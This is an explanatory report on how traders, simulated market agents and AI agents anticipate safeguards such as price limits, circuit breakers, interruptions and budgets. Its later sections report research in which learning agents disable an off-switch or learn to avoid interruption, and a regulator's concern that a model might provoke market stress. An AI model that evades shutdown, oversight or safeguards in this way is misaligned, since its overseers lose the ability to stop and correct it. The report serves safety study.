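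Danielsson and Shin (2003), in *Endogenous Risk*, describe a problem that arises even if every firm obeys its limit honestly. Suppose ten trading desks each hold €100 million of the same shares and are exactly at their limit of €2.33 million. If the standard deviation of daily returns doubles to 2%, each desk can hold only €50 million, so together they sell €500 million. Their selling pushes the price down and makes it more volatile. If that raises the standard deviation to 2.5%, each desk has to sell another €10 million.

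Danielsson and Shin compare this to London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed when it opened in 2000. People crossing it all adjusted their steps to keep their balance, and their shared rhythm made it sway more. Likewise, the selling builds up only if many firms are close to their limits and hold the same things. Otherwise, limits like these do little harm. For example, a desk using half its limit does not have to sell until the standard deviation has more than doubled.

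### Counting the cases just under a line

When people adjust to stay below a threshold, more cases than expected fall just under it and fewer fall just above. Economists call the pile-up bunching, and Kleven's (2016) review, *Bunching*, sets out the method for measuring it.

A researcher sorts cases into narrow bins by size and fits a smooth curve to the bins well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many cases each bin near the threshold would hold without the threshold. Suppose it predicts 200 home loans in every $5,000 bin around a limit, but the bin just under the limit holds 800 and each of the six bins above it holds 100. The 600 extra loans below the limit match the 600 missing above it, so the limit led about 600 borrowers to take smaller loans. Those who cut their loans the most borrowed about $30,000 less than they wanted.

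The estimate depends on the curve, and it is unreliable when the threshold is a round number, because people like to borrow round amounts such as $400,000 whether or not there is a rule. A threshold that changes from year to year helps, since a pile-up that moves with it is unlikely to have another cause.

American home loans meet this condition. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy loans from lenders, may not buy loans above a set size. Larger loans usually carry a higher interest rate, so borrowers have a reason to stay at or under the limit. The limit rose every year from 1997 to 2006. DeFusco and Paciorek (2017), in *The Interest Rate Elasticity of Mortgage Demand*, examined 2.7 million loans and found that loan sizes clustered sharply at the limit. They estimate that a one-percentage-point rise in the interest rate cuts the size of people's main home loan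 by 2% to 3%.

The method needs only a record of how much each party used, so it would work equally well on traders' positions or on AI agents with a spending budget. It would also show whether some firms settled just under 100:1, which the Italian averages do not show.

A pile-up of loans at the limit doesn't show where the excess borrowing went, so DeFusco and Paciorek also looked for second loans on the same homes. About a third of the response came from borrowers who kept their main loan under the limit and borrowed the rest separately, so they owed as much as before. The other two thirds was a real fall in borrowing. Anyone looking only at the main loans would have mistaken the whole response for a fall in borrowing, just as Amaranth's position looked smaller to anyone who could see only NYMEX.

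## What do programs do around these safeguards in simulated markets?

Amaranth's traders knew that one exchange limited their position and another did not, but a program in a simulated market has only the information and actions its designer gives it. It can learn about a safeguard if its behaviour changes with experience, its information reveals the safeguard's trigger or effects, and the safeguard lowers the score it learns from. Most simulated markets lack at least one of these conditions. They are still useful because a researcher can run the same market with and without the safeguard.

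### Traders that breed their own forecasts

Yeh and Yang, in *Do Price Limits Hurt the Market?*, built an artificial market in which 100 traders buy and sell one stock. Each trader has twenty formulas for predicting the next day's price and dividend. The formulas can combine the last five prices and dividends through arithmetic and if-then rules. Every five days, the trader replaces its worst formula using genetic programming, which usually splices together parts of two old formulas but sometimes alters one at random or creates one from scratch.

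The researchers ran the simulated market thirty times under each of six daily price limits and thirty times with no limit. Each run lasted 20,000 days. They compared days when the price closed at its limit with days when the market without limits moved at least as far.

| Daily limit | Price kept going the next day | The same, with no limit | Volume on the limit day | Volume the day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
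| 0.5% | 48% | 14% | +53% | −31% |
| 1% | 54% | 15% | +53% | −30% |
| 3% | 69% | 17% | +16% | −12% |
| 5% | 67% | 18% | +10% | −9% |
| 7% | 67% | 17% | −2% | +15% |
| 10% | 74% | 17% | −10% | +56% |

Large price moves mostly reversed the next day when there was no price limit, but mostly continued when there was a limit of 1% or more, as one would expect if the limit had cut them short. Under tight limits, both buyers and sellers were still present at the limit price, so they traded more that day. Under the widest limits, the price had already passed what most buyers would pay by the time it reached the limit, and traders waited until the next day.

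With a 3% daily price limit, the price typically moved 0.12% on the day after it closed at the limit, compared with 0.26% after a move of 3% or more in the unlimited market. Yeh and Yang credit the limit with curbing overreaction. Their traders start every forecast from today's price, so a rule that holds down today's price also holds down tomorrow's forecast. The drawback was slower adjustment. In sample runs with limits of 0.5% and 1%, the price drifted upward over thousands of days instead of settling into a range.

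These traders learn, but they could learn very little about the limit. It is not among their inputs, although a formula could reflect its effects, for example by predicting another rise after a rise of exactly 3%. The traders also plan only one day ahead and rank their formulas by how uncertain the forecasts are, so they suffer no penalty when they cannot sell. They therefore have no reason to sell early for fear of being unable to sell later.

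The limit affected some prices that it never blocked. When the price closed just short of a 5% limit, the move continued the next day in 28% of cases, compared with 16% in the market without a limit. This is probably because the formulas had evolved on a price history full of interrupted moves.

### A pile-up built into the rules

Mizuta and Yagi's *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates a market of 1,000 agents that never learn. Each agent forecasts the price from a fixed mixture of the share's true value, the recent trend and random noise. To cause a crash, the researchers temporarily turned 15% of all orders into immediate sales, as a faulty trading program might. Agents also begin to dump shares once the price falls far enough below their estimate of the share's value. When the safeguard was too loose to have any effect, the price fell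 by about 2,050 from 10,000.

Time in this model advances by one step with each order. Each safeguard takes effect once the price has moved a set amount from its level a fixed number of steps earlier.

A safeguard works only if it allows a slower fall than the crash would produce. The simulated crash moved the price about 0.052 points per step. A limit of 500 points over 5,000 steps allows 0.1 points per step, so it made no difference. A limit of 100 points over 10,000 steps allows only 0.01 points per step, and the price fell by 315 points on average under either a price limit or a circuit breaker.

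The price limit and the circuit breaker gave nearly the same result when their time window was at least as long as an unfilled order stays in the book, which was 10,000 steps. With a window of 2,000 steps and a distance of 20 points, the price fell by 302 points under the price limit and 207 under the circuit breaker. Under the price limit, sell orders piled up at the lowest allowed price. When that floor moved down, the old orders stayed where they were and new ones piled up at the new floor. Buyers had to get through these orders before the price could recover. When Mizuta and Yagi deleted orders beyond the limit, the gap between the safeguards shrank from 95 points to 3.

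Their results include an exception. With a distance of 500 points and a window of 20,000 steps, the price fell by 906 under the price limit and by 503 under the breaker. Deleting the orders hardly changed the gap between the two, so the pile-up cannot explain that gap.

Mizuta and Yagi built the pile-up of orders at the limit into their model. The simulated exchange moves any order priced beyond the limit to the limit, because they expect real investors to price their orders there once they know the exchange would reject anything further away. The agents did not learn to do this, so the model shows only what happens after traders adapt in this way.

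The simulation's set-up also makes the breaker look somewhat more effective. The period of faulty orders keeps running while the market is closed, so sales that would have happened during a halt are never made. The breaker would have less effect if sellers returned after the halt with all their orders. Mizuta and Yagi limit their conclusion to erroneous orders in single stocks.

Other models reproduce patterns from real halts. In *Market Behaviors under the Stock Index Circuit Breaker using an Agent-based Approach*, Dong, Li and colleagues found that a simulated index breaker trips more often when its trigger is tighter and when traders pay more attention to the index. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which shares its main title with the 2003 study of Taiwan, examined nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Prices accelerated before the halts, though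 trading volume fell in most cases, and a simulated market produced the same acceleration. Such a model shows that certain trading habits are enough to cause a magnet effect, but not that programs would acquire those habits.

### Learning traders without a pause

Lussange and Gutkin (2023), in *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality*, came closer to testing how programs adapt to a rule. Their 500 agents learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. One part of each agent learns to forecast the price, and another learns whether to buy, sell or hold and how aggressively to price the order. They calibrated the market to daily records of 642 London shares.

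The simulations varied the smallest allowed price step, the size of very large orders and the frequency of trading. Smaller price steps made prices more volatile and widened spreads, very large orders raised volatility, and more frequent trading improved the market. The simulations did not include a pause or a price limit.

The agents would have had trouble responding to one anyway. Each agent chooses an order based on its own forecast, recent volatility, the last trading volume and whether its cash and shareholdings are high or low, but not on how far the price is from any trigger. Adding that distance as low, medium or high would triple the number of situations it must learn about, from 108 to 324. With nine possible orders in each, it would have 2,916 combinations to try instead of 972.

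The only safeguard in this market permanently bars an agent from trading once its wealth has fallen between 50% and 60% from that year's peak. The researchers did not vary this limit, so their results do not show whether agents learned to be careful near it.

### Language models with fixed habits

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models trade, then filled a simulated market with agents that had the same habits. They showed each model 108 market snapshots, three times each, and had it choose whether to buy, sell or hold. Each snapshot gave recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and half also included an unsourced headline claiming that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

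| | gpt-5.6-luna | deepseek-v4-flash | gemini-3.5-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold after the headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Response to falling prices alone | Never traded | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall, if the holding was already losing money | Bought in up to 67% of cases with a new holding; sold in up to 33% with a losing one |

When the models sold after the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares in one order. They also sold in response to some real hoaxes, and all three sold everything after the fake press release that briefly sent the American company Emulex's share price down sharply in 2000. Gemini often recognised the 2013 hoax in which hackers announced an attack on the White House, and sold in only 28% of cases. When Wang and Saxena replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President", it sold in 96%, apparently because it had been recalling the event rather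 than assessing the claim.

The simulated market runs for an hour in one-second steps. The share is worth $100, and traders who know this buy when the price is lower, at a limited speed. Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, about as long as one published multi-agent trading system takes to reach a decision. The agents take their turns at different moments. Wang and Saxena ran the market with 0 to 800 agents and hit it with three shocks:

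- a fake headline, which on its own lowers the price by 0.1%,
- a moderate sell-off of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which on its own lowers it by 2.6%,
- and a large sell-off of 220,000 shares over five minutes, which on its own lowers it by 9.2%, about as far as the Flash Crash of 2010.

After the headline, the price fell at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, it fell that much in every run, whichever model they copied. Four hundred agents together hold 120,000 shares, the same number sold in the moderate sell-off, but their sales pushed the price down 9.6%, compared with 2.6% in that sell-off. They sold within four minutes instead of ten, faster than buyers could absorb the shares, and each sale moves the price further when the market is already volatile.

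The agents could also worsen a price fall they had not started. With 800 DeepSeek agents, the large sell-off lowered the price by 23.7%. Luna agents did not worsen either sell-off, because they do not respond to price changes.

Wang and Saxena then tested several safeguards. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| | Fake headline | Moderate sell-off | Large sell-off |
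|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no safeguard | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Limit up-limit down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Freeze on agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Ban on trading after a 3% loss | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |

Limit up-limit down never paused trading in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its band follows the recent average, so it moved down with the price. Suppose the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes. The average over the last five minutes is $96.80, which puts the lower edge of a 5% band at $91.96, so the share has lost 8% without touching the band. In the large sell-off, which was faster, the rule paused trading twice per run and made the fall smaller, but the agents still deepened the fall.

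The freeze on agents' orders worked much better because it reacts to how far the price falls within one minute, relative to its usual swings in calm periods. It then stops new orders from the agents for ten minutes, without waiting for a language model's decision. But it can also trigger when there is no shock. In an hour without one, it did so an average of 0.6 times in a market of 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times in one of 400 Gemini agents, because Gemini's own purchases move the price.

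A loss limit can either sell an agent's shares or stop the agent from trading. Wang and Saxena tried a stop-loss, an order that sells automatically once the holder has lost 3%. With it, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past 3% and triggered their stop-losses too. When agents that lost 3% had to stop trading and keep their shares instead, this chain reaction could not happen. The price still fell at least 5% in 6% of runs, because agents sold on the news before any of them had lost 3%.

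Unlike the people in earlier sections, these agents do not adapt to any of the safeguards. They buy and sell with the probabilities that Wang and Saxena measured from the snapshots, regardless of what happened to them earlier. Limit up-limit down therefore failed because of how fast the price fell, not because any agent tried to get around it.

The safeguards that worked have not been tested on agents that learn, either. An agent that learned it would lose the right to sell after a 3% loss might start selling after 2%. If enough agents did so, the ban on trading would produce the same wave of sales as the stop-loss. Wang and Saxena had Luna make live decisions in 15 runs instead of using its measured habits, and the price crashed about as often. Luna was responding to prices that its own agents had moved, but each call used the same short prompt, so the agents could not learn from earlier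 crashes.

The number of agents needed for a crash depends on the set-up. When each agent decided on its own schedule, every one to ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents and 97% of runs with 600. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash and 400 always did. A market five times as deep crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. The brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September 2026, but these are comparable to the simulated agents only if they hold the same share and react alike.

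### Strategies that nobody programmed

An agent that sells before a trigger is reached acts partly on what it expects others to do. Research on collusion shows that learning programs can find such strategies without being told to.

Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 1 yuan more than its price, and every lot they buy raises the price by 0.10. If each buys whatever is best for itself given the other's order, each buys about 3.3 lots and earns 1.11. If both hold back and buy 2.5 lots, each earns 1.25. But this is hard to sustain, because if one trader buys 2.5 lots, the other can earn 1.41 by buying 3.75. Both will keep their orders small only if each expects that buying more now would reduce its later profits.

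According to the review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that informed traders using reinforcement learning came to hold back their trading without agreeing or communicating. Prices then reflected less of what the traders knew, and liquidity worsened.

They identified two causes. In some markets, the traders learned to punish each other for trading too much. In others, the traders all learned badly in the same way and never discovered that larger orders would be profitable. The review's term for this is "artificial stupidity", and it can persist even when prices are efficient.

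If simulated agents trade calmly near a trigger, they may have learned that a halt would hurt them, or they may not have tried selling early often enough to learn that it is profitable. A researcher can tell these apart by changing one agent's behaviour near the trigger and checking whether it earns more.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, ran a similar check on programs that set prices for two competing firms. The programs could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds. In 36% of simulations, they had learned punishments that made it unprofitable for either firm to cut its price for one round. If a round lasted a minute, 50,000 rounds would take about 128 American trading days, and if it lasted a day, about 200 years. An agent could finish them much faster in a simulator, but would learn only about the safeguards the simulator includes.

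Researchers have begun to study language models in the same position. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a market in which two traders learn a share's value before everyone else and cannot see each other's orders. The prompt instructs each model to maximise its own total profit and does not mention cooperation. Each model can write itself a note of up to 60 words for the next round, which gives it a way to learn from experience that Wang and Saxena's agents lacked.

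### The missing experiment

Ackert and colleagues tested human traders in the same laboratory market with a closure, with a short halt and with neither. An equivalent test for programs would train one group of agents in a market that pauses at a known trigger and another in the same market without the pause. Both groups would then trade in a falling market. The two markets work identically until the price reaches the trigger, so if the agents trained with the pause sell sooner, they must have learned to do so. Moving them to a market without the pause would show whether they keep selling early.

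Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study of what programs do around these safeguards in simulated markets, though the field is large enough that the searches may have missed one. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies up to the end of September 2026, 80 of which tested systems whose decisions led to trades in simulations, historical data or live markets. Agents in this literature adapt in several ways, including keeping written memories of past trades, training further and rewriting their own strategy code. Only 47 of the 80 studies stated their transaction costs, so many of them leave out a market feature much more common than a trading halt.

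Some of the necessary tools exist. *FinEvo* (2026) presents a simulator that can mix rule-based agents, reinforcement learners and language models, and lists experiments on market rules among its uses. Kemler, Nasrallah and Veryzhenko train neural networks and other programs on order book data to predict large price moves that could trigger a circuit breaker. An exchange could use such a forecast to prepare for a halt, and a trader could use it to sell before the halt.

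The experimenter has to decide what happens to sell orders during a halt. If they vanish, as the faulty ones do in Mizuta and Yagi's model, agents lose little by waiting and have less reason to rush. If they all come back at the reopening, an agent that waited must sell alongside everyone else, so selling early looks much better. How the agents are scored matters just as much. Being unable to sell won't hurt the score of a program that earns points for accurate forecasts, but it will be a problem for one that must repay a loan by the end of the day.

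## Would AI agents learn to anticipate the limits placed on them?

There is no experiment on trading halts, so the closest evidence comes from agents that face simpler limits, such as an off-switch or a computing budget. An agent can learn to act ahead of a limit if it can tell how close the trigger is, if its reward falls when the limit takes effect, and if it meets the limit often enough to connect it with the lower reward. It might meet the limit in training, in its notes on earlier runs or in text it has read.

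### What an agent needs to find out

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small test worlds, each a grid of squares that an agent crosses to reach a goal. In one of them, the agent loses 30 points for crossing a square on the short route, but only if a supervisor is present, which happens in half the runs. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. Both learning programs tested took the short route when the supervisor was absent. An agent without that information would have to treat every run alike, responding only to the average penalty of 15 points.

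The harder a useful response to a safeguard is to find, the more often an agent must encounter the safeguard before learning that response. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes an agent that earns points by standing on a blue square, while a human can press a button that moves the agent away. By trial and error, the agent discovers that it can walk to the button, disable it and return to the square. This earns 9,945 points, slightly below the maximum. The discovery takes longer when the button is further from the square.

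Suppose a trading agent tries selling early on 5% of the occasions when a price nears the level that triggers a pause. If it traded everything in the 2016 European sample, it would see nearly a thousand interruptions a month and try selling early almost fifty times. If it could learn only from the four American market-wide halts of March 2020, there would be an 81% chance that it never tried selling early.

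A language model can also learn about a limit without encountering it. Its training data probably covers bank runs, circuit breakers and the magnet effect, so it might sell early on the first day of a new rule, as a person could. The data may also include findings that trading calms near a limit, since researchers have reported both effects.

### Learning from an off-switch

Researchers first studied the problem with robots in mind. A robot that learns while people keep stopping it may learn to avoid being stopped. A learning agent is safely interruptible if interruptions do not teach it to seek or avoid them.

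Suppose an agent gets 10 points for completing a task. On the direct route, a supervisor pauses the agent half the time, which ends the task with 0 points. A detour avoids the supervisor but lowers the score by 2 points.

| | Value of direct route | Value of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that averages what it received | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Detour |
| Agent that learns as if uninterrupted | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 | Direct route |

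The averaging agent would take the detour whenever the chance of a pause was above 20%. It would avoid the supervisor without being told to, because the pauses reduce its reward from the direct route.

Many learning programs keep a score for each action in each place. At the point where the supervisor steps in, the agent can go on or stop. If the supervisor makes it stop, the agent counts the 0 toward its score for stopping, and its score for going on stays at 10. Q-learning, a common method, values a place by the best score available there, so the agent values this place at 10 and takes the direct route. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the score of the action that actually followed. Because the supervisor stops the agent half the time, an agent using Sarsa values the place at 5 and takes the detour.

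*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, unless it is modified to learn from the action it would have chosen itself. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, so a robot that learns from the shutdowns stays indoors.

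Their proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruptions would prevent. The agent therefore obeys the button only some of the time at first, and the chance that it obeys rises toward 100%. On one schedule that meets their conditions, the chance is about 86% after 1,000 steps and 93% after a million. Even the later failure rate would be hard to accept for an emergency stop on a real machine, though the schedule allows for the worst case, in which someone tries to interrupt at every step.

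Leike and colleagues tested the theory in a grid where an agent loses a point for each step and earns 50 for reaching the goal. The agent must pass through a square where, half the time, the test program holds it until the run ends. It can switch off this interruption by taking a longer path over a button. A2C, which learns from its own behaviour as Sarsa does, learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicted.

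Each program was trained twenty times from different random starts, for a million steps each time. The worst quarter of the runs were discarded, so the published results look steadier than the full set would. Rainbow's result also depended on a small code change that made it record the action that took place, not the one it had proposed, when an interruption overrode its choice.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) later showed that the programs differ because of whether they value the next step by the action they would choose or by the action that takes place after the override. Researchers had thought the reason was that Q-learning can learn the best behaviour while following some other behaviour, whereas Sarsa learns the value of what it is doing. But one version of Sarsa learns from its own behaviour and still ends up matching Q-learning.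 Evolution strategies, which search for whatever behaviour earns the most in total, take overrides fully into account and so have a reason to avoid them.

They describe two ways such an agent might do this. It could steer toward situations where the override constrains it less, as Amaranth did when it built its gas position on an exchange without limits. Or it could adjust its immediate action to avoid triggering the override, as a trader does by sending an order just under a size limit.

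### Why a trading halt is harder to ignore

Q-learning ignores the button only because the button overrides the agent's own action. In a trading halt, the exchange refuses everyone's orders without taking control of the agent, and the price may be lower when trading resumes. To the agent, this is part of how the market works. If the pause in the worked case is just part of the direct route, going on gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 the other half. Q-learning then scores going on at 5 and takes the detour, as Sarsa does.

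A program that is safely interruptible in the laboratory can therefore still learn to sell before a halt. A developer could remove halts from the data the agent learns from, but trading firms have little reason to, because an agent that ignores halts may end the day holding falling shares that it could have sold before the halt. In the warehouse, the person who presses the button can also choose the learning program, whereas in a market the exchange sets the safeguard and the trading firm chooses the program.

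Orseau and Armstrong left open the case closest to a known trigger, in which the agent learns beforehand that it will be interrupted. They wanted a robot that knows it will be switched off at two in the morning to prepare its work, and thought this might need a completely different solution. For a trader, preparing may mean selling early, which is sensible for one agent but moves the price toward the trigger for everyone else.

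### Learning from other agents' interruptions

An agent can also learn from interruptions that happen to someone else. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car is never interrupted itself, but it gets more reward for arriving quickly, so it learns to follow too closely. Adam can then no longer brake safely, even when there is snow on the road.

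Using a safely interruptible program in each car would not solve this. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that agents can remain unaffected by interruptions if each one sees what all the others do and updates its scores independently of interruptions. Agents that see only their own actions fail even in very simple games, because they learn from the interrupted behaviour of the others. They can succeed if a signal marks every interruption and the program deletes the affected experience.

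Traders on a stock exchange are closer to the agents that see only their own actions, because the order book is usually anonymous. Halts are easy to detect because the exchange announces them. But deleting the halt period from the agent's data would not remove what it learned in the minutes before, when others were already selling because they feared a halt.

### Agents trained to avoid being stopped

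Some developers teach robots by penalising them whenever a human steps in. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show how this can go wrong in a simulated spacecraft landing. An emergency stop ends the attempt if the craft descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid the stop learned to stay away from the ground, so it avoided every stop but never landed.

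Their analysis also shows why such an agent acts early. Some actions don't cause a stop directly but lead to a position from which a stop is unavoidable. An agent that minimises stops has to avoid these actions too, so it changes course well before the trigger. A market maker's program that lost points for every halt might likewise stop offering to trade as a price neared its limit. The drop in trading would look like a cooling-off effect, but it would also leave sellers with nobody to sell to.

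Pronovost and colleagues got better results when they started with an agent that had some prior knowledge of landing and penalised departures from its initial behaviour. The agent then improved under a wide range of stopping rules, including ones that gave little information about the task.

Interest in these questions has moved from theory toward rules for deployed systems. A paper on drones, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), treats work like that of Langlois and Everitt as the closest formal account of a human briefly taking control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes interruptibility among its principles and calls for developers to place shutdown controls outside the agent's reasoning and provide a series of steps, from throttling and pausing up to full termination.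 The deployer decides when each step applies, so each step has a trigger that an agent might learn.

### Language models on a budget

Language-model agents often work under a cap on tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), calls to other software, or steps. An agent can learn to anticipate such a cap more easily than a trading halt, because it can see how much it has left and it often runs out, which can end its task.

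Showing a capable model its remaining budget is sometimes enough to make it plan around a limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) includes examples of Gemini 2.5 Pro searching the web to answer hard questions. When the model could see how many tool calls it had left, it planned differently with a large budget than with a small one. Without this information, it searched exhaustively, ran out of calls and got the answer wrong. These are selected examples, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

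Small models need an incentive to stay within a budget, even when they can see it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen3.5 models that completed requests by writing code over many turns. The prompt stated the total and remaining budget every turn, but the models struggled to finish within it before training. Rewarding only task success helped much less than also penalising them for exceeding the budget. Agents trained with the penalty also adjusted to budgets they had never seen and, when the budget was a number of steps, to an unfamiliar set of tasks.

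This is good evidence that the reward matters as well as the information. The details of the penalty matter too. Lamb and colleagues compared eleven ways of scoring, and three simple ones show the differences:

| Outcome | Task success only | Overspending scores 0 | Overspending scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within budget | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Success over budget | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Failure within budget | 0 | 0 | 0 |
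| Failure over budget | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An agent near the end of its budget can give up and score 0, or continue and either finish, scoring 1, or overspend. If overspending also scores 0, the agent has nothing to lose by continuing. If overspending scores −1, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of finishing within budget is above 50%. The same cap can therefore lead an agent to gamble at the last minute or to give up early, depending on the penalty for overspending.

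In the experiments, the fixed penalty of −1 generally kept agents within budget most reliably, while a penalty that grew smoothly with the amount overspent most often gave the highest rate of success within a given budget. Both penalties let an agent overspend during training and see how the task might have ended, which an agent that the program cuts off at the limit never sees.

Larger models can also misjudge how close they are to running out of budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempt four kinds of task without a budget. They then replayed each run turn by turn, asking the same model how much more it would need to finish, or whether finishing was impossible. In all twenty combinations of model and task, underestimates outnumbered overestimates.

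In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They predicted failure only in the last fifth. Models that performed better on the tasks made only slightly better predictions. Such an agent will not hurry or economise as a cap approaches, because it does not anticipate reaching it. Training can change this quickly. It raised a small model's accuracy in predicting whether it could finish from 25.5% to about 90%, although the model remained poor at estimating the amount it needed.

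The models in this experiment had no reason to save while they worked, because the estimates came afterwards. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) uses a more direct test. It sets budgets above and below the level at which a different tool becomes the sensible choice, and checks whether each of seven agents switches tools.

Agents can stop early for reasons other than a budget. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which asks whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable tools, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite often declared its task complete early in the run. Judged by its spending alone, it might have seemed cautious. When the researchers removed the cutoff and reran the affected cases, some agents improved substantially, but for most the shortfall had other causes.

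Agents can also overstep a stated limit, either because they lose track of it or because exceeding it helps them finish the task.

Nobody else can spend an agent's private token budget, so the agent has no reason to hurry, as traders do in a market run. If fifty agents shared one daily allowance of requests, each would have a reason to use it early, much as the fifty shareholders had a reason to sell once others' sales brought a halt closer. Lamb and colleagues and Lin and colleagues tested agents with their own budgets, so their results are little evidence of whether agents would race each other to use a shared one.

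### What officials and economists expect

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole British financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that if many firms rely on similar models, they could build up similar positions and sell together under stress. The committee also said a model might learn that stress gives it more chances to profit, and so act to make stress more likely.

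That second concern goes further than early selling, because the agent would be trying to cause the trouble. It would need to have profited from several episodes of stress, real or simulated, and have enough money to move the price. China's wealthy speculators met both conditions in the shares of small companies, where prices often hit their ceilings. A single agent could hardly do the same to a national index, but many agents that learned the same lesson might.

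In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, the International Monetary Fund expected AI to make markets more efficient, but also faster and possibly more volatile under stress. It advised regulators and exchanges to consider whether to add or change their responses to sudden price moves, including circuit breakers and the rules on how much cash traders must put up. This advice concerns crashes that AI trading might start. A better-calibrated breaker would help with those, but traders could learn the new trigger too.

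The scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, reached similar conclusions in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025). They say that AI's speed and the use of similar models by many firms could make a crisis worse, and that rules such as circuit breakers may need adjusting. They also warn that models trained on past data may cope badly with rare events. However, a model that has seen few halts has also had little chance to learn to leave the market before one.

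In a crisis, each bank or fund has to decide whether to stay or run, and the right choice depends on what the others do. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will help each firm decide sooner, so a crisis that once took days might take minutes or hours.

They suggest that central banks may need to announce in advance that they will lend or buy when prices fall by a certain amount, rather than hide their triggers, though they accept that a badly designed promise would give firms an incentive to exploit it. With such an announcement, programs would have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that is profitable only if prices fall further. A promised buyer makes it safer to wait, whereas a halt or gate takes away the chance to sell and so gives traders a reason to leave before it takes effect.

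None of these bodies or economists had observed AI agents rushing toward a trigger. Their warnings are based on theory and on the behavior of people and simpler programs, so they describe plausible dangers but can't be used to estimate how likely those dangers are.

### Would agents adapt faster than people?

Speed is the reason officials mention most, but a trading program that can send an order in a few thousandths of a second still learns about a trigger only as often as it meets one. Language models also take time to decide. In the 2026 simulation of language-model traders, each agent made a decision once every four minutes. At that pace, an agent would have had one or two chances to react on 9 March 2020, when the S&P 500 reached its trigger a little over four minutes after the opening, and about fifty on 18 March, when the halt came almost three and a half hours after the opening.

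A firm could avoid the delay by having the model write a rule overnight, such as "sell if the index is down 6%", for a fast program to carry out. The model would then need to make only one slow decision.

Shared models could make a run more sudden, though not necessarily more likely. If the fifty shareholders in the earlier example all used the same model with the same information, they would probably all sell or all hold together, instead of selling one after another. They lose less if everyone holds, so the model would do better to hold, provided it predicts that its copies will too. But the owners would differ in their debts, instructions and holdings, and the most exposed might still sell first.

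A language model that has read about magnet effects has a head start over an agent that learns by trial and error, but it is hard to tell what the model learned from its reading. In a test on past events, a model that sells just before the halt on 9 March 2020 may simply remember what happened that day. In the survey by Xia and colleagues, 50 of the 80 studies that tested trading systems reported using test data from after the training period. The other 30 provide weaker evidence that an agent had learned anything it could use in a new crisis.

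Most models of early selling do not involve panic, so the first reason usually given for doubting that agents would rush to sell, that programs do not panic, offers little reassurance. A program that calculates well would sell early for the same reasons as the investors in those models, though it would have much less reason to if it had no debts or bills to pay.

Many trading agents would presumably work for institutions, whose record is mixed. Institutions showed no significant rush near Taiwan's daily price limits, but they led the run from prime money market funds in March 2020. An agent managing a company's cash would face the same choice about whether to withdraw, with the same bills to pay, and it could easily check every fund's liquid assets each morning.

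Market-wide halts are rare, which is a better reason to expect agents to adapt to them slowly. An agent may meet message limits and spending caps many times a day, so if this reasoning is right, agents will adapt first to the limits that apply to them individually. Agents that can read a rulebook could anticipate a market-wide halt without ever having experienced one, but Lin and colleagues' results suggest that even a capable model may notice too late how close it is.

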